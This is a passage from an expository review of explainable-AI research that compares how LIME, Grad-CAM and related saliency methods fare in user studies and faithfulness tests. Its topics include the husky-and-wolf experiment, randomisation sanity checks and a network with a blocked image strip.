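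The Grad-CAM maps explained the brick type the network was most confident was present, so those predictions were probably better than average. For LIME, Cian and colleagues displayed the 40 superpixels with the largest positive weights, instead of the usual five. Showing a fixed number puts LIME at a disadvantage when the evidence is concentrated on one brick, because the display also includes patches that hardly matter, whereas a Grad-CAM map fades out there.

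In the Grad-CAM maps, the network seemed to respond sometimes to the background, sometimes to all the bricks together and sometimes to exactly one brick. Cian and colleagues found LIME's maps hard to interpret. On a poster about the study, they linked this to the network's short training and advised against using LIME until later in training. But a faithful map of a network that responds to the background and confuses similar bricks should be messy. The study did not include a deletion test, which could have shown whether LIME's maps were messy because of the network or because of LIME.

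### A hundred choices from ten people

Each participant answered ten questions. Each question showed a photograph with both maps, without labels showing which method produced each, and the participant had to choose one. Participants could not answer "neither" or "no difference", so the result cannot show whether they found either map good.

The 100 answers came from only ten people, and one person's answers tend to resemble each other. Someone who likes smooth colours may choose Grad-CAM every time. A standard correction reduces the number of answers to an effective number:

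effective number = 100 / (1 + 9ρ)

Here ρ measures how alike one person's answers are, from 0 (no more alike than answers from different people) to 1 (always the same). The intervals below are approximate 95% confidence intervals for the share of choices that would go to Grad-CAM.

| ρ | Effective number of answers | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 71% to 87% |
| 0.3 | 27 | 62% to 91% |
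| 1 | 10 | 49% to 94% |

The range includes an even split only in the extreme case, so these participants probably did have a real preference for Grad-CAM. Cian and colleagues do not give the figures needed to tell how general it was. If all ten people chose Grad-CAM eight times out of ten, nearly everyone leaned the same way. If eight people always chose Grad-CAM and two always chose LIME, the total would be the same, but a different group of ten could easily have split six to four.

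The survey also asked how familiar participants were with deep learning. Cian and colleagues conclude in one place that Grad-CAM suited users of varied expertise, and in another that the trust scores depended on expertise. Ten people are too few to support either conclusion. The survey was also limited to ten photographs and one network, which adding participants would not fix.

### Trust without the prediction

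Cian and colleagues withheld the network's prediction so that participants would not simply favour explanations of correct predictions. This removed one bias, but participants needed the prediction to judge the maps. Suppose a photograph contains a red plate and a blue wheel, and the map highlights the red plate. The map supports the prediction if it was "red plate" but exposes a mistake if it was "blue wheel". Participants who don't know the prediction can see only that the map marks a brick neatly.

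Trust was also a questionable goal for this network. More than half of its "present" answers were wrong, so an explanation that made people more cautious would arguably have been better. The 80% might therefore count against Grad-CAM, but it does not prove that Grad-CAM misled anyone, because a person can prefer one of two maps and still distrust the network.

Cian and colleagues described their evaluation as informal and limited by time, and they warned in the poster that Grad-CAM's advantage is "not a general rule". They recommended using both methods, because Grad-CAM shows whether the network can tell one brick from another, while LIME provides a simple linear model and marks patches with clear borders. This advice is reasonable, but they did not test whether people learn more from both maps than from one.

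### Ratings of GLIME and LIME

LIME might do better with people if its maps were more stable. Tan, Tian and Li (2023), in *GLIME*, blame its instability on the weights it gives to altered copies. In their account, a copy with h hidden patches has the weight

π = exp(−h / σ²)

with σ = 0.25 by default. For an image with 20 patches, a copy with one patch hidden has a weight of about 10⁻⁷, and a copy with half of them hidden has about 10⁻⁷⁰. Most copies have about half their patches hidden, so almost all the weights are negligible. The ridge penalty then dominates the regression and pushes all the patch weights towards zero, and the random choice of copies largely determines their order.

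GLIME instead samples copies that are close to the original image. One version hides fewer patches in each copy and counts all copies equally. Another adds small random changes to the image, so it doesn't need a fill colour. On ImageNet photographs, LIME's lists of the top 20 patches overlapped by only about 0.4 on average between runs, even with more than 2,000 copies. GLIME's lists became stable with 200 to 400 copies.

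This diagnosis does not match LIME's released software as Garreau and Mardaoui describe it, in which a copy with half its patches hidden still has a weight of 0.50. The LIME in Tan and colleagues' experiment also had an R² close to zero at the default setting, so it may have been much worse than the version most people use. Their stability result for the patch-hiding version is also doubtful, because at σ = 0.25 their formula hides each patch in only about one copy in nine million. Almost every copy would then be the unaltered photograph, which gives GLIME no information about which patches matter.

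Tan and colleagues then had people rate both methods from 1 to 5 in two surveys of ten participants each. In the first, participants rated how well explanations of correct predictions matched their intuition. In the second, they rated how much explanations of wrong predictions helped them understand the model and find the reason for the mistake.

| Predictions | LIME | GLIME | Images on which GLIME scored higher |
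|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2.96 | 3.37 | 7 of 10 |
| Wrong | 2.33 | 3.42 | 10 of 10 |

The first result could easily be due to chance. If the two methods were equally good, one or the other would win on at least seven out of ten images about a third of the time. Also, the question about intuition measures plausibility, not faithfulness.

The second result is stronger, because one method would be preferred on all ten images by chance in only about one in 500 surveys. The survey question was also closer to the purpose of explanations. But Tan and colleagues did not test whether participants could correctly name the cause of the mistake. The ratings show that GLIME seemed more helpful to participants, and a convincing but false explanation of a mistake could get the same score.

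### Contrastive explanations of faces

In a much larger survey, Luss, Chen and colleagues (2020) told participants the classifier's prediction. Their paper, *Generating Contrastive Explanations with Monotonic Attribute Functions*, compared LIME and Grad-CAM with their own method, CEM-MAF, which produces contrastive explanations. These identify what would have to be different for the classifier to choose another label. The classifier sorted photographs of celebrities into eight classes, such as "young male, smiling".

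A CEM-MAF explanation has two parts. The "pertinent positive" is a small set of superpixels that is enough for the classifier to give the same label. The "pertinent negative" is a generated face with a different label, and a list of the features the method added, such as makeup or a fringe. For a face labelled "male", the explanation might be that it has no makeup.

Luss and colleagues recruited 200 people who worked in information technology through the paid-task website Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each person completed 24 trials. Each trial showed a photograph, a sentence stating the prediction and one explanation, which the participant rated for usefulness on a five-point scale. The participant then saw a second explanation and rated how much it added to the first.

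Participants rated CEM-MAF slightly more useful than Grad-CAM and LIME. Most of its advantage came from the pertinent negatives, since its pertinent positives scored about the same as Grad-CAM. CEM-MAF also added more as a second explanation than Grad-CAM or LIME did.

The pertinent negatives came with a list of features in words, whereas with LIME and Grad-CAM people had to work out what the marked areas meant. Luss and colleagues themselves suggest that people preferred the pertinent negatives for this reason. People may therefore have preferred words to heat maps, and labels such as "mouth" or "hair" might have improved the ratings of LIME and Grad-CAM.

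How LIME was displayed mattered here as well. To make the comparison fair, Luss and colleagues showed only as many LIME superpixels as the pertinent positive contained. In a separate automatic test on the same kind of photograph, pertinent positives averaged 16 superpixels and LIME's explanations averaged 75. The restriction probably lowered LIME's ratings, because participants found visual explanations with few superpixels less useful.

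That dislike of small explanations is a problem for usefulness ratings in general, because participants can give a low score to an explanation that provides a valuable warning. Some pertinent positives had only two superpixels, and Luss and colleagues point out that these could identify a classifier that needs suspiciously little evidence.

Participants also could not tell whether the words were accurate. CEM-MAF used additional networks to recognise the listed features, and the one for "oval face" was right on only 63.7% of test images. One of the published explanations nevertheless attributes the label "not smiling" to the absence of an oval face. A participant could sincerely choose the top answer on the usefulness scale, that the explanation helped them "completely understand" which features the system had used, and still be mistaken about those features.

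### Grad-CAM against other rivals

The result of a forced choice also depends on which maps are offered. In *ShapBPT*, Rashid, Amparore and colleagues (2026) had 20 people rank four maps for each of four photographs by how helpful they were for understanding a prediction, which gave 80 rankings. The ShapBPT method estimates Shapley values for regions that follow the colours and shapes in the image.

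| Method | Ranked first | Average rank |
|---|---|---|
| ShapBPT | 51% | 1.79 |
| Grad-CAM | 33% | 2.41 |
| LIME | 10% | 2.56 |
| SHAP with rectangular regions | 6% | 3.24 |

People ranked Grad-CAM first more than three times as often as LIME, but the two methods' average ranks were close. When Grad-CAM did not come first, its average rank was about 3.1, compared with 2.7 for LIME. Opinion was therefore more divided on Grad-CAM, which a survey of only people's favourites would not have shown.

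In another survey, Grad-CAM was the least popular option. Prabhakaran, Rocchi and Franchi (2026) tested MorphoSHAP, a method that assigns Shapley values to shapes in the image. Participants preferred it in 60.1% of trials, ShapBPT in 24.6% and Grad-CAM in 15.2%. But when they had to name the object in a photograph from only the parts a map had kept, they were right 91.7% of the time with Grad-CAM and 89.7% with MorphoSHAP.

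The two-point difference is small, and the 976 trials came from only 43 people. Still, people did at least as well with the map they liked least as with the one they liked best. The naming task tests whether people can still recognise the object, not whether they understand the classifier. Neither task included LIME.

### Trust in smoother maps

*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi, 2026) allows a more direct check on rated trust because it also reports how accurate the networks were. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi trained networks in three ways and showed people plain gradient maps from each. The first network had ordinary training. The second had adversarial training, which uses images that an algorithm has altered slightly to cause mistakes. The third had adversarial training and an extra layer that blurs its internal feature maps, which makes the gradient maps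 smoother.

Sixty-five graduate students with experience in computer vision rated maps for 20 images from Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, without knowing which network had produced each map. For trust, they rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed with the statement "Based on this explanation, I trust the model's classification." They also rated whether the map gave enough information to understand the decision, and chose the most comprehensible of three maps shown side by side. The last two columns give each network's accuracy on ordinary test images.

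| Training | Enough information | Trust | Most comprehensible | Fashion-MNIST accuracy | CIFAR-10 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.08 | 2.02 | 15% | 89.9% | 90.9% |
| Adversarial | 2.99 | 3.08 | 27% | 79.9% | 80.5% |
| Adversarial with smoothing | 3.33 | 3.14 | 58% | 80.3% | 80.8% |

People gave the lowest trust ratings to the most accurate network. The network with smoothing made about twice as many mistakes on ordinary images, but its trust rating was more than a point higher. Its gradient maps were not much more faithful than the ordinary network's. On a measure based on the ROAD test, where higher is better, they scored 0.23 compared with 0.22 on Fashion-MNIST, and 0.24 compared with 0.20 on CIFAR-10.

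The participants' comments suggest they responded to how the maps looked. They described the ordinary network's maps as "too noisy" and said the smoothed ones matched the object better. Grad-CAM's maps are also smooth, which may have helped it against LIME's 40 patches on the LEGO photographs, although Bhusal and colleagues tested neither method.

Their trust was partly justified. On Fashion-MNIST images altered to cause mistakes, the smoothed network was right 66.8% of the time, compared with 9.5% for the ordinary one. Someone who expects such attacks has good reason to prefer the smoothed network, and adversarial training often produces cleaner gradient maps. But participants rated a statement about the classification in front of them, and for an ordinary photograph the network with the noisy map was more likely to be right.

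The reported statistics overstate how certain these results are. The published test values are consistent with each other only if the analysis used about 840 ratings and treated them as independent, although each person gave many of them. That number also doesn't match the design, since 65 people rating 20 images for each of three networks would give 3,900 ratings per question. The difference of more than a point between the ordinary and smoothed networks is probably real. The difference in trust between the two adversarially trained networks, 3.08 versus 3.14, is too small to matter.

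## Whether explanations help people judge a classifier

Researchers can test whether explanations help by asking people to find a classifier's flaw or predict its output. These tasks have a right answer, whereas preferences and ratings do not. In these tests, explanations helped people find a flaw that researchers had planted, but were much less useful for recognising ordinary mistakes. Few studies have tested LIME and Grad-CAM on the same task.

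### The husky and wolf test

Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 other photographs, it predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom and "husky" otherwise, whatever the animal looked like.

Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken at least one machine learning course saw ten photographs with the husky-or-wolf classifier's prediction for each. Eight predictions were correct. The classifier had called a husky on snow a wolf and a wolf without snow a husky. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations and answered the same questions. Three evaluators read the answers and decided by majority whether each student had mentioned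 either the snow or the background as something the classifier used.

| | Before LIME | After LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

At least 13 students named the snow only after seeing the explanations, too many to be due to chance. However, no comparison group looked at the photographs a second time without LIME, and hearing the same questions again may have prompted some students to look harder. The numbers also imply that at least one student named the snow and still trusted the classifier.

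The flaw was easy to find. Nearly half the students named it from the photographs alone, since both of the classifier's mistakes pointed to it. A small identification code on a scanned page, which LIME with SLIC often ranked far down its list, would have been a harder test. The grey fill may also have made the flaw easier to find, because it changes white snow far more than the released software's default fill would.

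In a second experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues, participants chose between two text classifiers that sorted messages by whether they were about Christianity or atheism. One was more accurate on the original test messages (94.0% against 88.6%) but less accurate on new web pages (57.3% against 69.0%), because it relied on clues such as authors' names. People without expertise in machine learning were good at picking the classifier that did better on the web pages when they saw lists of the words most important to each classifier. They did well with both LIME and a simpler explanation method, but better with LIME. The result may not apply to images, because a word is easier to interpret than a highlighted patch.

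### Choosing the most accurate of three classifiers

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational Explanations*, set a similar task with photographs. They used three ImageNet classifiers: Swin Transformer (84.1% accuracy), VGG-16 (71.6%) and AlexNet (56.5%). Participants saw five images with each classifier's explanations and had to choose the classifier that would be most accurate on new images. All three classifiers gave the five images the same labels, so participants could only use the explanations to choose.

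The 60 participants came from business, engineering, the humanities and science, and none had taken part in research on explainable AI. Each saw explanations from one method: LIME, Grad-CAM, integrated gradients or SHAP, which estimates Shapley values. Each method had 15 participants. The table shows their results before they received any help, averaged over three equal groups. Guessing would give 33%.

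| Method | Correct choices | Self-rated understanding, 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 79% | 4.00 |
| SHAP | 47% | 3.93 |
| LIME | 36% | 4.27 |
| Integrated gradients | 21% | 3.73 |

The published averages are consistent with five choices per person, or 75 per method. That would mean people made 59 correct choices with Grad-CAM and 27 with LIME, compared with 25 expected from guessing. The gap between the two methods is too large to be chance, even with so few people. With integrated gradients, people would have made only 16 correct choices, so the maps may have led them to choose the less accurate classifiers.

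### How the researchers selected the images

Zhang and colleagues generated maps for many ImageNet images and kept only the images on which the more accurate classifiers had the more reasonable explanations, so participants did not see a random sample. They considered an explanation more reasonable if it marked features unique to the predicted class and avoided irrelevant ones.

This selection linked a map's appearance to the classifier's accuracy in the test. Someone who always chose the classifier whose maps marked the animal most convincingly would score well without knowing how Grad-CAM works. The same rule could fail on unselected images. In the study by Bhusal and colleagues, the network most accurate on ordinary images had the noisiest gradient maps. The 79% therefore does not measure how often Grad-CAM would reveal the best of three classifiers in practice.

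Zhang and colleagues selected the images this way to find out whether people could understand explanations that did contain useful information. They did not present the task as a test of the explanations themselves. With random images, a low score could mean either that people misread the maps or that the maps contained no information about accuracy.

But the researchers also picked the images separately for each method, which makes the methods hard to compare. The differences between classifiers may have been more obvious in the Grad-CAM images. People may have scored low with LIME because they misunderstood its patches, or because the three classifiers' patches looked too similar on the images chosen for LIME. Using the same images for all four methods would have ruled out the choice of images as a cause of the differences in scores.

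### Asking questions about an explanation

After the first round, Zhang and colleagues divided the participants into three groups of 20. One group spent 15 minutes rereading an explanation. Another discussed it with LLaVA-1.5, a general-purpose model that answers questions about images. The third used EMCEE, a version of LLaVA-1.5 that the researchers had trained to discuss explanations. Everyone then repeated the test. The table gives the percentage of correct choices before and after.

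| Method | Rereading | LLaVA-1.5 | EMCEE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 80 → 84 | 76 → 84 | 80 → 92 |
| SHAP | 44 → 48 | 48 → 60 | 48 → 80 |
| LIME | 36 → 32 | 36 → 44 | 36 → 52 |
| Integrated gradients | 20 → 24 | 24 → 28 | 20 → 44 |

Averaged over the four methods, scores rose by 21 percentage points with EMCEE, 8 with LLaVA-1.5 and 2 with rereading. The improvements differed between the groups by a statistically significant amount. The figures for individual methods are much less certain because each combination of method and group had only five people. For example, LIME's 16-point rise with EMCEE represents four more correct choices out of 25.

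The maps also left much unexplained. Of the 358 questions participants asked the two chatbots, 168 were about the explanation in front of them, such as what the colours meant, and 87 were about basic ideas, such as what a deep learning model is. Annotators judged only about 83% of a sample of 30 EMCEE answers to be factually correct, yet participants' trust in the explanations rose after they used EMCEE, whichever explanation method they had seen.

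Three of the same researchers had earlier tried the task with human experts in *May I Ask a Follow-up Question?* (2023). Participants believed they were talking to a computer, but an expert typed the answers. These conversations, half about LIME and half about Grad-CAM, also improved people's choices and their self-rated understanding and trust. LIME may therefore be difficult partly because its users know so little about it, which a better introduction could fix.

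### Predicting what the classifier will answer

A more demanding test removes the explanation and measures whether people have learned how the classifier behaves. Colin, Fel and colleagues ran such a test with 1,150 people in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021). They compared six saliency methods, including Grad-CAM but not LIME.

In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the classifier's labels and, in most groups, an explanation. They then predicted the classifier's labels for seven new images shown without explanations. One comparison group saw no explanations in any round. Another saw maps of what stands out in the photograph, which did not depend on the classifier.

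Colin and colleagues divided each group's accuracy by the accuracy of the group without explanations, so a score above 1 means the explanations helped. On huskies and wolves, people without explanations predicted 61.6% of the labels correctly, averaged over the three rounds, and people who had studied Grad-CAM maps predicted 82.5%. The score for Grad-CAM is therefore 82.5 / 61.6 = 1.34.

| Explanation | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
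|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| Plain gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient × input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Map unrelated to the classifier | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

The first task repeated the husky and wolf test with a similarly biased classifier and added the comparison group that Ribeiro and colleagues had lacked. The classifier had mislabelled half of the images, so recognising the animals did not help participants. Grad-CAM, occlusion and SmoothGrad gave statistically significant improvements. Because occlusion covers parts of the image much as LIME does, its result makes the original finding for LIME more believable, although the task did not test LIME itself.

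In the second task, the classifier distinguished two families of plants by their leaves, which laypeople cannot tell apart by shape. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients helped significantly, but Grad-CAM did not. The order may have changed because a coarse map can mark a large area of snow but not the fine veins and edges of a leaf.

The third task used kit foxes and red foxes from ImageNet, a pair that the classifier often confused. No method helped. Colin and colleagues suggest that a saliency map shows which parts of an image the classifier relied on, but not which features of those parts it used. If a map marks the ears of both kinds of fox, the user still does not know whether their size, shape or colour mattered. They also found that maps were less useful when the marked regions of the two classes looked alike, which supports this explanation. It is plausible, but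 the evidence comes from only three pairs of classes, and the fox result may not apply to the rest of ImageNet.

Better deletion scores were not associated with more useful maps, and if anything the relation was slightly negative. The method that scores best on a deletion test therefore does not necessarily help people more than other methods, and LIME's scores on such tests are weaker evidence of its usefulness.

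### Telling correct predictions from mistakes

In *HIVE*, a set of 19 experiments with 950 people, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) examined whether explanations help people notice a classifier's errors. They tested Grad-CAM and three networks designed to be easier to interpret, but not LIME. They mainly used photographs of birds, whose species most participants could not have named. They also hid the class labels so that people had to rely on the explanations.

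In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. With Grad-CAM, they accepted 72.4% of the correct predictions and 67.2% of the wrong ones for birds, and 70.8% of the correct predictions and 55.2% of the wrong ones for ImageNet photographs. Kim and colleagues attribute this trust in wrong predictions to confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret evidence as supporting what one already believes. But no group judged the predictions without explanations, so the experiment cannot show how much of the trust came from Grad-CAM. In the skin lesion survey, which measured confidence before and after participants saw an explanation, the explanation raised confidence in a wrong label.

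In another task, participants saw four Grad-CAM maps for the same bird, each for a different species, and chose the map for the true species. They also chose the species they thought the classifier had predicted. Guessing would give 25% accuracy on both questions.

| Question | Classifier was right | Classifier was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Which species is correct? | 71.2% | 26.4% |
| Which species did the classifier predict? | 69.2% | 53.6% |

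When the classifier was wrong, participants could often tell from the maps which species it had chosen, but they did no better than chance at identifying the true one. The maps therefore did not show them that the classifier had made a mistake. Participants may have assumed that the most convincing map was for the correct species, although it was more often for the one the classifier preferred.

Müller (2024) reviewed 68 user studies of saliency maps in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* and found similar limits. The maps sometimes improved performance, but quite often had no effect or even harmed it. They usually helped people judge the image only when the AI was right, and judge the AI only when it was wrong. The results also depended heavily on the comparison group, so a study without one, such as the original husky test, may overstate the benefit.

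### Boxes drawn by people

Some researchers use human annotations as a cheaper substitute for participants. Oliva and Lago-Fernández (2026), in *A Human-Centered Validation of the Explainability-Performance Coefficient*, did this for a new measure of faithfulness. Their coefficient compares the classifier's accuracy when it sees only the highest-ranked pixels with its accuracy when it sees only the rest:

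EPC(k) = (k / 100) × (accuracy with the top pixels − accuracy with the rest) / original accuracy

Here k is the percentage of pixels that count as "the rest". Suppose the classifier's original accuracy is 0.9 and, with k = 80, its accuracy is 0.8 on the top fifth of the pixels and 0.3 on the other four fifths. The coefficient is 0.8 × (0.8 − 0.3) / 0.9 = 0.44, while a perfect ranking would normally give 0.8. The final score summarises all values of k, and 1 is normally the best result.

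For the human part of the image test, Oliva and Lago-Fernández measured how many of the top 1% of pixels fell inside boxes that people had drawn around the objects. Nobody used the explanations for a task, so this tested localisation rather than understanding. The classifier was MobileNet, a small convolutional network.

| Method | Score, constant fill | Score, blurred fill | Top pixels inside the box |
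|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.06 | 0.80 | 78% |
| Linear integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.68 | 79% |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | −0.02 | 0.47 | 71% |
| Gradient × input | −0.05 | 0.41 | 70% |
| Grad-CAM | 0.21 | 0.20 | 65% |

With a blurred fill, the methods with higher scores also placed more of their top pixels inside the boxes, and Oliva and Lago-Fernández concluded that their score agrees with human judgement. But with a constant fill, Grad-CAM scored highest and matched the boxes worst. They argue that the constant fill creates artificial edges, which lower the scores of finely detailed maps. Even if they are right, results from five methods and one classifier are limited evidence for their conclusion.

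Their own examples show why comparing maps with a box is a poor substitute for testing them on users. On one photograph of a parachutist, Grad-CAM's top pixels all lay in the sky, outside the box. When the researchers kept only those pixels, the classifier still gave the correct label a probability of 96%. The map had exposed a real shortcut, like the snow behind the wolves, but it scored zero for its match with the box. In *HIVE*, too, Kim and colleagues found almost no relation between how well Grad-CAM located the object and how confident participants were in the prediction.

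Oliva and Lago-Fernández left LIME out of the photograph test because they considered it too slow. On handwritten digits, LIME scored −0.50. They describe a version with one coefficient per input value and do not mention superpixels, so this result may not apply to the usual LIME for images. When they multiplied each coefficient by the pixel's value, the score rose to 0.39.

### Overconfidence in easy explanations

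People often do not notice that they have misunderstood an explanation. In the test with three classifiers, participants who saw LIME did little better than guessing, and those who saw Grad-CAM scored 43 percentage points higher. Yet the LIME group rated their understanding at 4.27 out of 7 and the Grad-CAM group at 4.00. With 15 people per method, the difference between the ratings could be chance, but a survey of self-rated understanding would have missed the gap in correct choices.

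Sokol and Flach observed the same mismatch in a pilot study comparing LIME with their own method, LIMEtree. Participants found LIME easy but answered questions poorly when using it. A pilot by the developers of a rival method is weak evidence by itself, but LIME's format probably explains the result. A list of highlighted patches is simple to read, but readers may be tempted to add up the weights, which would be misleading for patches with overlapping evidence, like those in the "Eskimo dog" photograph. LIMEtree fits one regression tree to the probabilities of several classes at once. A tree takes more effort to read, but it can show that the effect of one patch depends on another.

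Feedback can reduce this overconfidence slightly. In *HIVE*, participants rated their understanding of the explanation method at 3.7 on average after an introduction and 3.8 after the task, where 3 meant "fair" and 4 meant "good". When Kim and colleagues told them their scores, the average rating fell to 3.5. Several participants said they had done worse than they expected, and none said they had done better.

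Participants still valued explanations enough to accept more errors in exchange for them. Kim and colleagues asked how accurate a classifier without explanations would have to be before participants preferred it to one with explanations. On average, participants wanted its accuracy to be 6.2% higher for low-risk uses such as identifying birds, and 10.9% higher for high-risk uses such as autonomous driving.

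## Explanations that look right and are wrong

A person looking at a saliency map can see whether it covers the object, but not whether the classifier used the object. A map that marks what people expect is plausible, but it is faithful only if the classifier relied on what the map marks. The table shows how the two properties can combine when a classifier labels a photograph "wolf".

| Classifier relied on | Map marks the wolf | Map marks the snow |
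|---|---|---|
| The wolf | plausible and faithful | implausible and unfaithful |
| The snow | plausible but unfaithful | implausible but faithful |

A viewer can see whether an explanation looks sensible but not whether it shows what the classifier used. In the husky and wolf test, the classifier relied on snow, so someone who preferred sensible-looking maps would have rejected a correct map that highlighted the snow and accepted a wrong one that highlighted the animal.

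Example pictures were a common form of evidence in early work on saliency maps. In *An Introduction to Deep Visual Explanation* (2017), Babiker and Goebel described a framework called "deep visual explanation". They argued that visualisation gives the fastest insight into a complex model, and supported this mainly with visualisations from simple image classification tasks. In a companion paper that year, they used Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, to select the parts of a network most relevant to a prediction, and then highlighted the corresponding pixels. Example pictures show that a method can produce sensible-looking maps, but not that the highlighted pixels affected the prediction.

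### Randomisation tests

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed that, at a minimum, a map that explains what a network has learned should change when that learning is destroyed. In their first test, they replaced the network's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back towards the input, and compared each new map with the original. In their second, they trained a network to memorise shuffled labels for the training images. Its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

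Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM passed the randomization test, which checks whether a map changes when the network's learned weights are replaced with random ones. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies guided backpropagation by the Grad-CAM map, failed because their maps hardly changed when the upper layers had random weights. Integrated gradients and gradient × input gave mixed results. Both multiply by pixel values, so the object's outline can remain visible even after the learned weights are replaced.

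Adebayo and colleagues also showed that an edge detector, a simple filter that does not use the classifier, produces pictures much like some saliency maps. A crisp outline of a bird may therefore come from the photograph rather than the network. SWAG, the superpixel method that beat LIME on deletion, took its pixel values from guided backpropagation, so a good deletion score does not guarantee that those values depend on the whole network.

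The 2018 tests did not include LIME. Scrambling a network would change LIME's weights, because LIME calculates them from the network's outputs. But the superpixel borders depend only on the photograph, so LIME could still highlight patches that follow the animal's outline.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, disputed what the tests prove and argued that some of the results came from the choice of tasks. For example, if a picture contains only a white digit on a black background, a trained network and a random one may both respond mainly to the digit, so faithful maps of the two would look similar.

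Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023) raised two more objections to the test in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. A method that outputs random noise passes easily, because its map changes every time. When only the upper layers are randomized, strongly active channels in the layers below will probably still contribute strongly to the output, so a faithful map should keep some of its structure. They concluded that the test is not suitable for ranking methods. It can still expose a method whose maps barely depend on the network, but a bigger change in the map is not necessarily better.

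*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) adds that similar maps can result from different calculations. The researchers treated a saliency map as the sum of many paths from the network's output back to the pixels. They measured how much the paths of two networks differed, on a scale from 0 (identical paths) to 1 (no paths in common). Randomising the first layer already changed the paths, and the distance soon levelled off near its value for fully random networks. Yet on a vision transformer, maps from one form of layer-wise relevance propagation kept a rank correlation of 0.454 with the originals even when every layer was random. Across images, the change in the paths was almost unrelated to the change in the map. Similarity between two maps is therefore weak evidence that two networks work in the same way.

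### Grad-CAM on a network with a blocked strip

In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2025) tested Grad-CAM and seven related methods on a network that could not use the bottom of the image. They modified VGG16 by permanently setting some of its weights to zero, which disconnected the lower 9 rows of its final 14-by-14 grid from the layers that make the decision. The upper rows of the grid also draw on pixels further down, so only the bottom 54 of the image's 224 pixel rows (24%) cannot affect the output.

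The network still worked reasonably well. Its first choice was correct for 66.5% of ImageNet's validation images, compared with 71.5% for the same network without the block.

The test images contained two objects of the same class, one above the other, with the lower one in the blocked strip. In one set, Taimeskhanov and colleagues stacked pairs of ImageNet photographs. For the other, they used image generators. They measured how strongly each map marked the strip:

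μ = ‖map values in the blocked strip‖ / ‖all map values‖

The double bars mean the square root of the sum of squared values. The table gives the average of μ × 100, and the correct score is 0.

| Method | Stacked photographs | Generated images |
|---|---|---|
| HiResCAM | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Score-CAM | 19.9 | 18.5 |
| Ablation-CAM | 21.0 | 20.8 |
| Grad-CAM | 22.7 | 21.6 |
| XGrad-CAM | 23.8 | 22.8 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8 | 28.5 |
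| Opti-CAM | 32.7 | 32.0 |
| Eigen-CAM | 51.7 | 55.8 |

Every method except HiResCAM marked the blocked strip to some extent. The score μ is based on squared values, so it is not the strip's share of the map. Grad-CAM's 22.7 corresponds to only about 5% of the sum of squares. A uniform map would score 49. Most methods scored lower, which means they favoured the visible part of the image, but Eigen-CAM scored higher.

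HiResCAM succeeded because it multiplies each cell of a feature map by that cell's own gradient, while Grad-CAM multiplies every cell by the average gradient. Suppose a feature map has the value 3 in all four cells of a two-by-two grid. The gradient is 0.4 in each upper cell and 0 in each lower cell, because the lower cells are disconnected. Grad-CAM averages these gradients to 0.2 and gives every cell 0.6, including the two that the network cannot use. HiResCAM gives the upper cells 1.2 and the lower cells 0.

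Taimeskhanov and colleagues also proved that, for a simple untrained network with half of its grid disconnected and more than 20 feature maps, Grad-CAM's expected value at any position is at least a positive constant times the overall brightness of the pixels there. Grad-CAM therefore tends to mark any area that contains something, whether or not the network uses it. The proof covers only random weights, but the experiment shows the problem can persist after training.

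A viewer would probably not notice this error, because when a picture has an elephant in each half, a map that marks both elephants looks better than one that marks only the upper one. The randomisation tests also missed the problem, since Grad-CAM had passed them.

How much information Grad-CAM loses by averaging gradients depends on the network's design. VGG16 gives each position in the final grid its own weights, so the gradient varies from cell to cell and averaging it loses information. ResNet-50 averages each feature map over the whole grid before its last layer, so the gradient is the same in every cell and Grad-CAM loses nothing by averaging it.

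### How LIME treats patches that the classifier ignores

Taimeskhanov and colleagues did not test LIME on their network, but a result proved by Garreau and Mardaoui predicts how it would behave. When LIME uses many altered copies and counts them about equally, a patch's weight approaches the average score with the patch visible minus the average with it hidden, the same difference used in the husky example. If the classifier ignores the patch, as it ignored the dog's body, the two averages are equal and the weight is zero.

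This result applies to any classifier whose scores have an upper and lower limit, including deep networks. On the network with the blocked strip, LIME should therefore give a weight close to zero to any superpixel wholly inside the strip. A superpixel that crosses the edge could get a positive weight because of its visible part, and LIME would then highlight some of the blocked area. LIME showed a similar weakness on AttributionLab's hand-built network, where it failed with segments that did not match the evidence.

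Because LIME uses a limited number of altered copies of the image, patches the classifier ignores usually get weights near zero rather than exactly zero. LIME usually highlights five patches, so if the classifier used only two, the other three may appear only because of random variation or small effects of how the copies are weighted.

LIME's weights depend on what it fills hidden patches with, so a weight of zero does not prove that the classifier ignores a patch. Garreau and Mardaoui showed this with a linear model on a handwritten digit. The model's coefficients were largest in the lower right corner, where the image was black. LIME filled hidden patches with black, so hiding that corner changed nothing and its weight was zero. That weight correctly reflects the effect of blacking out the corner, but a white mark there would have changed the model's output considerably.

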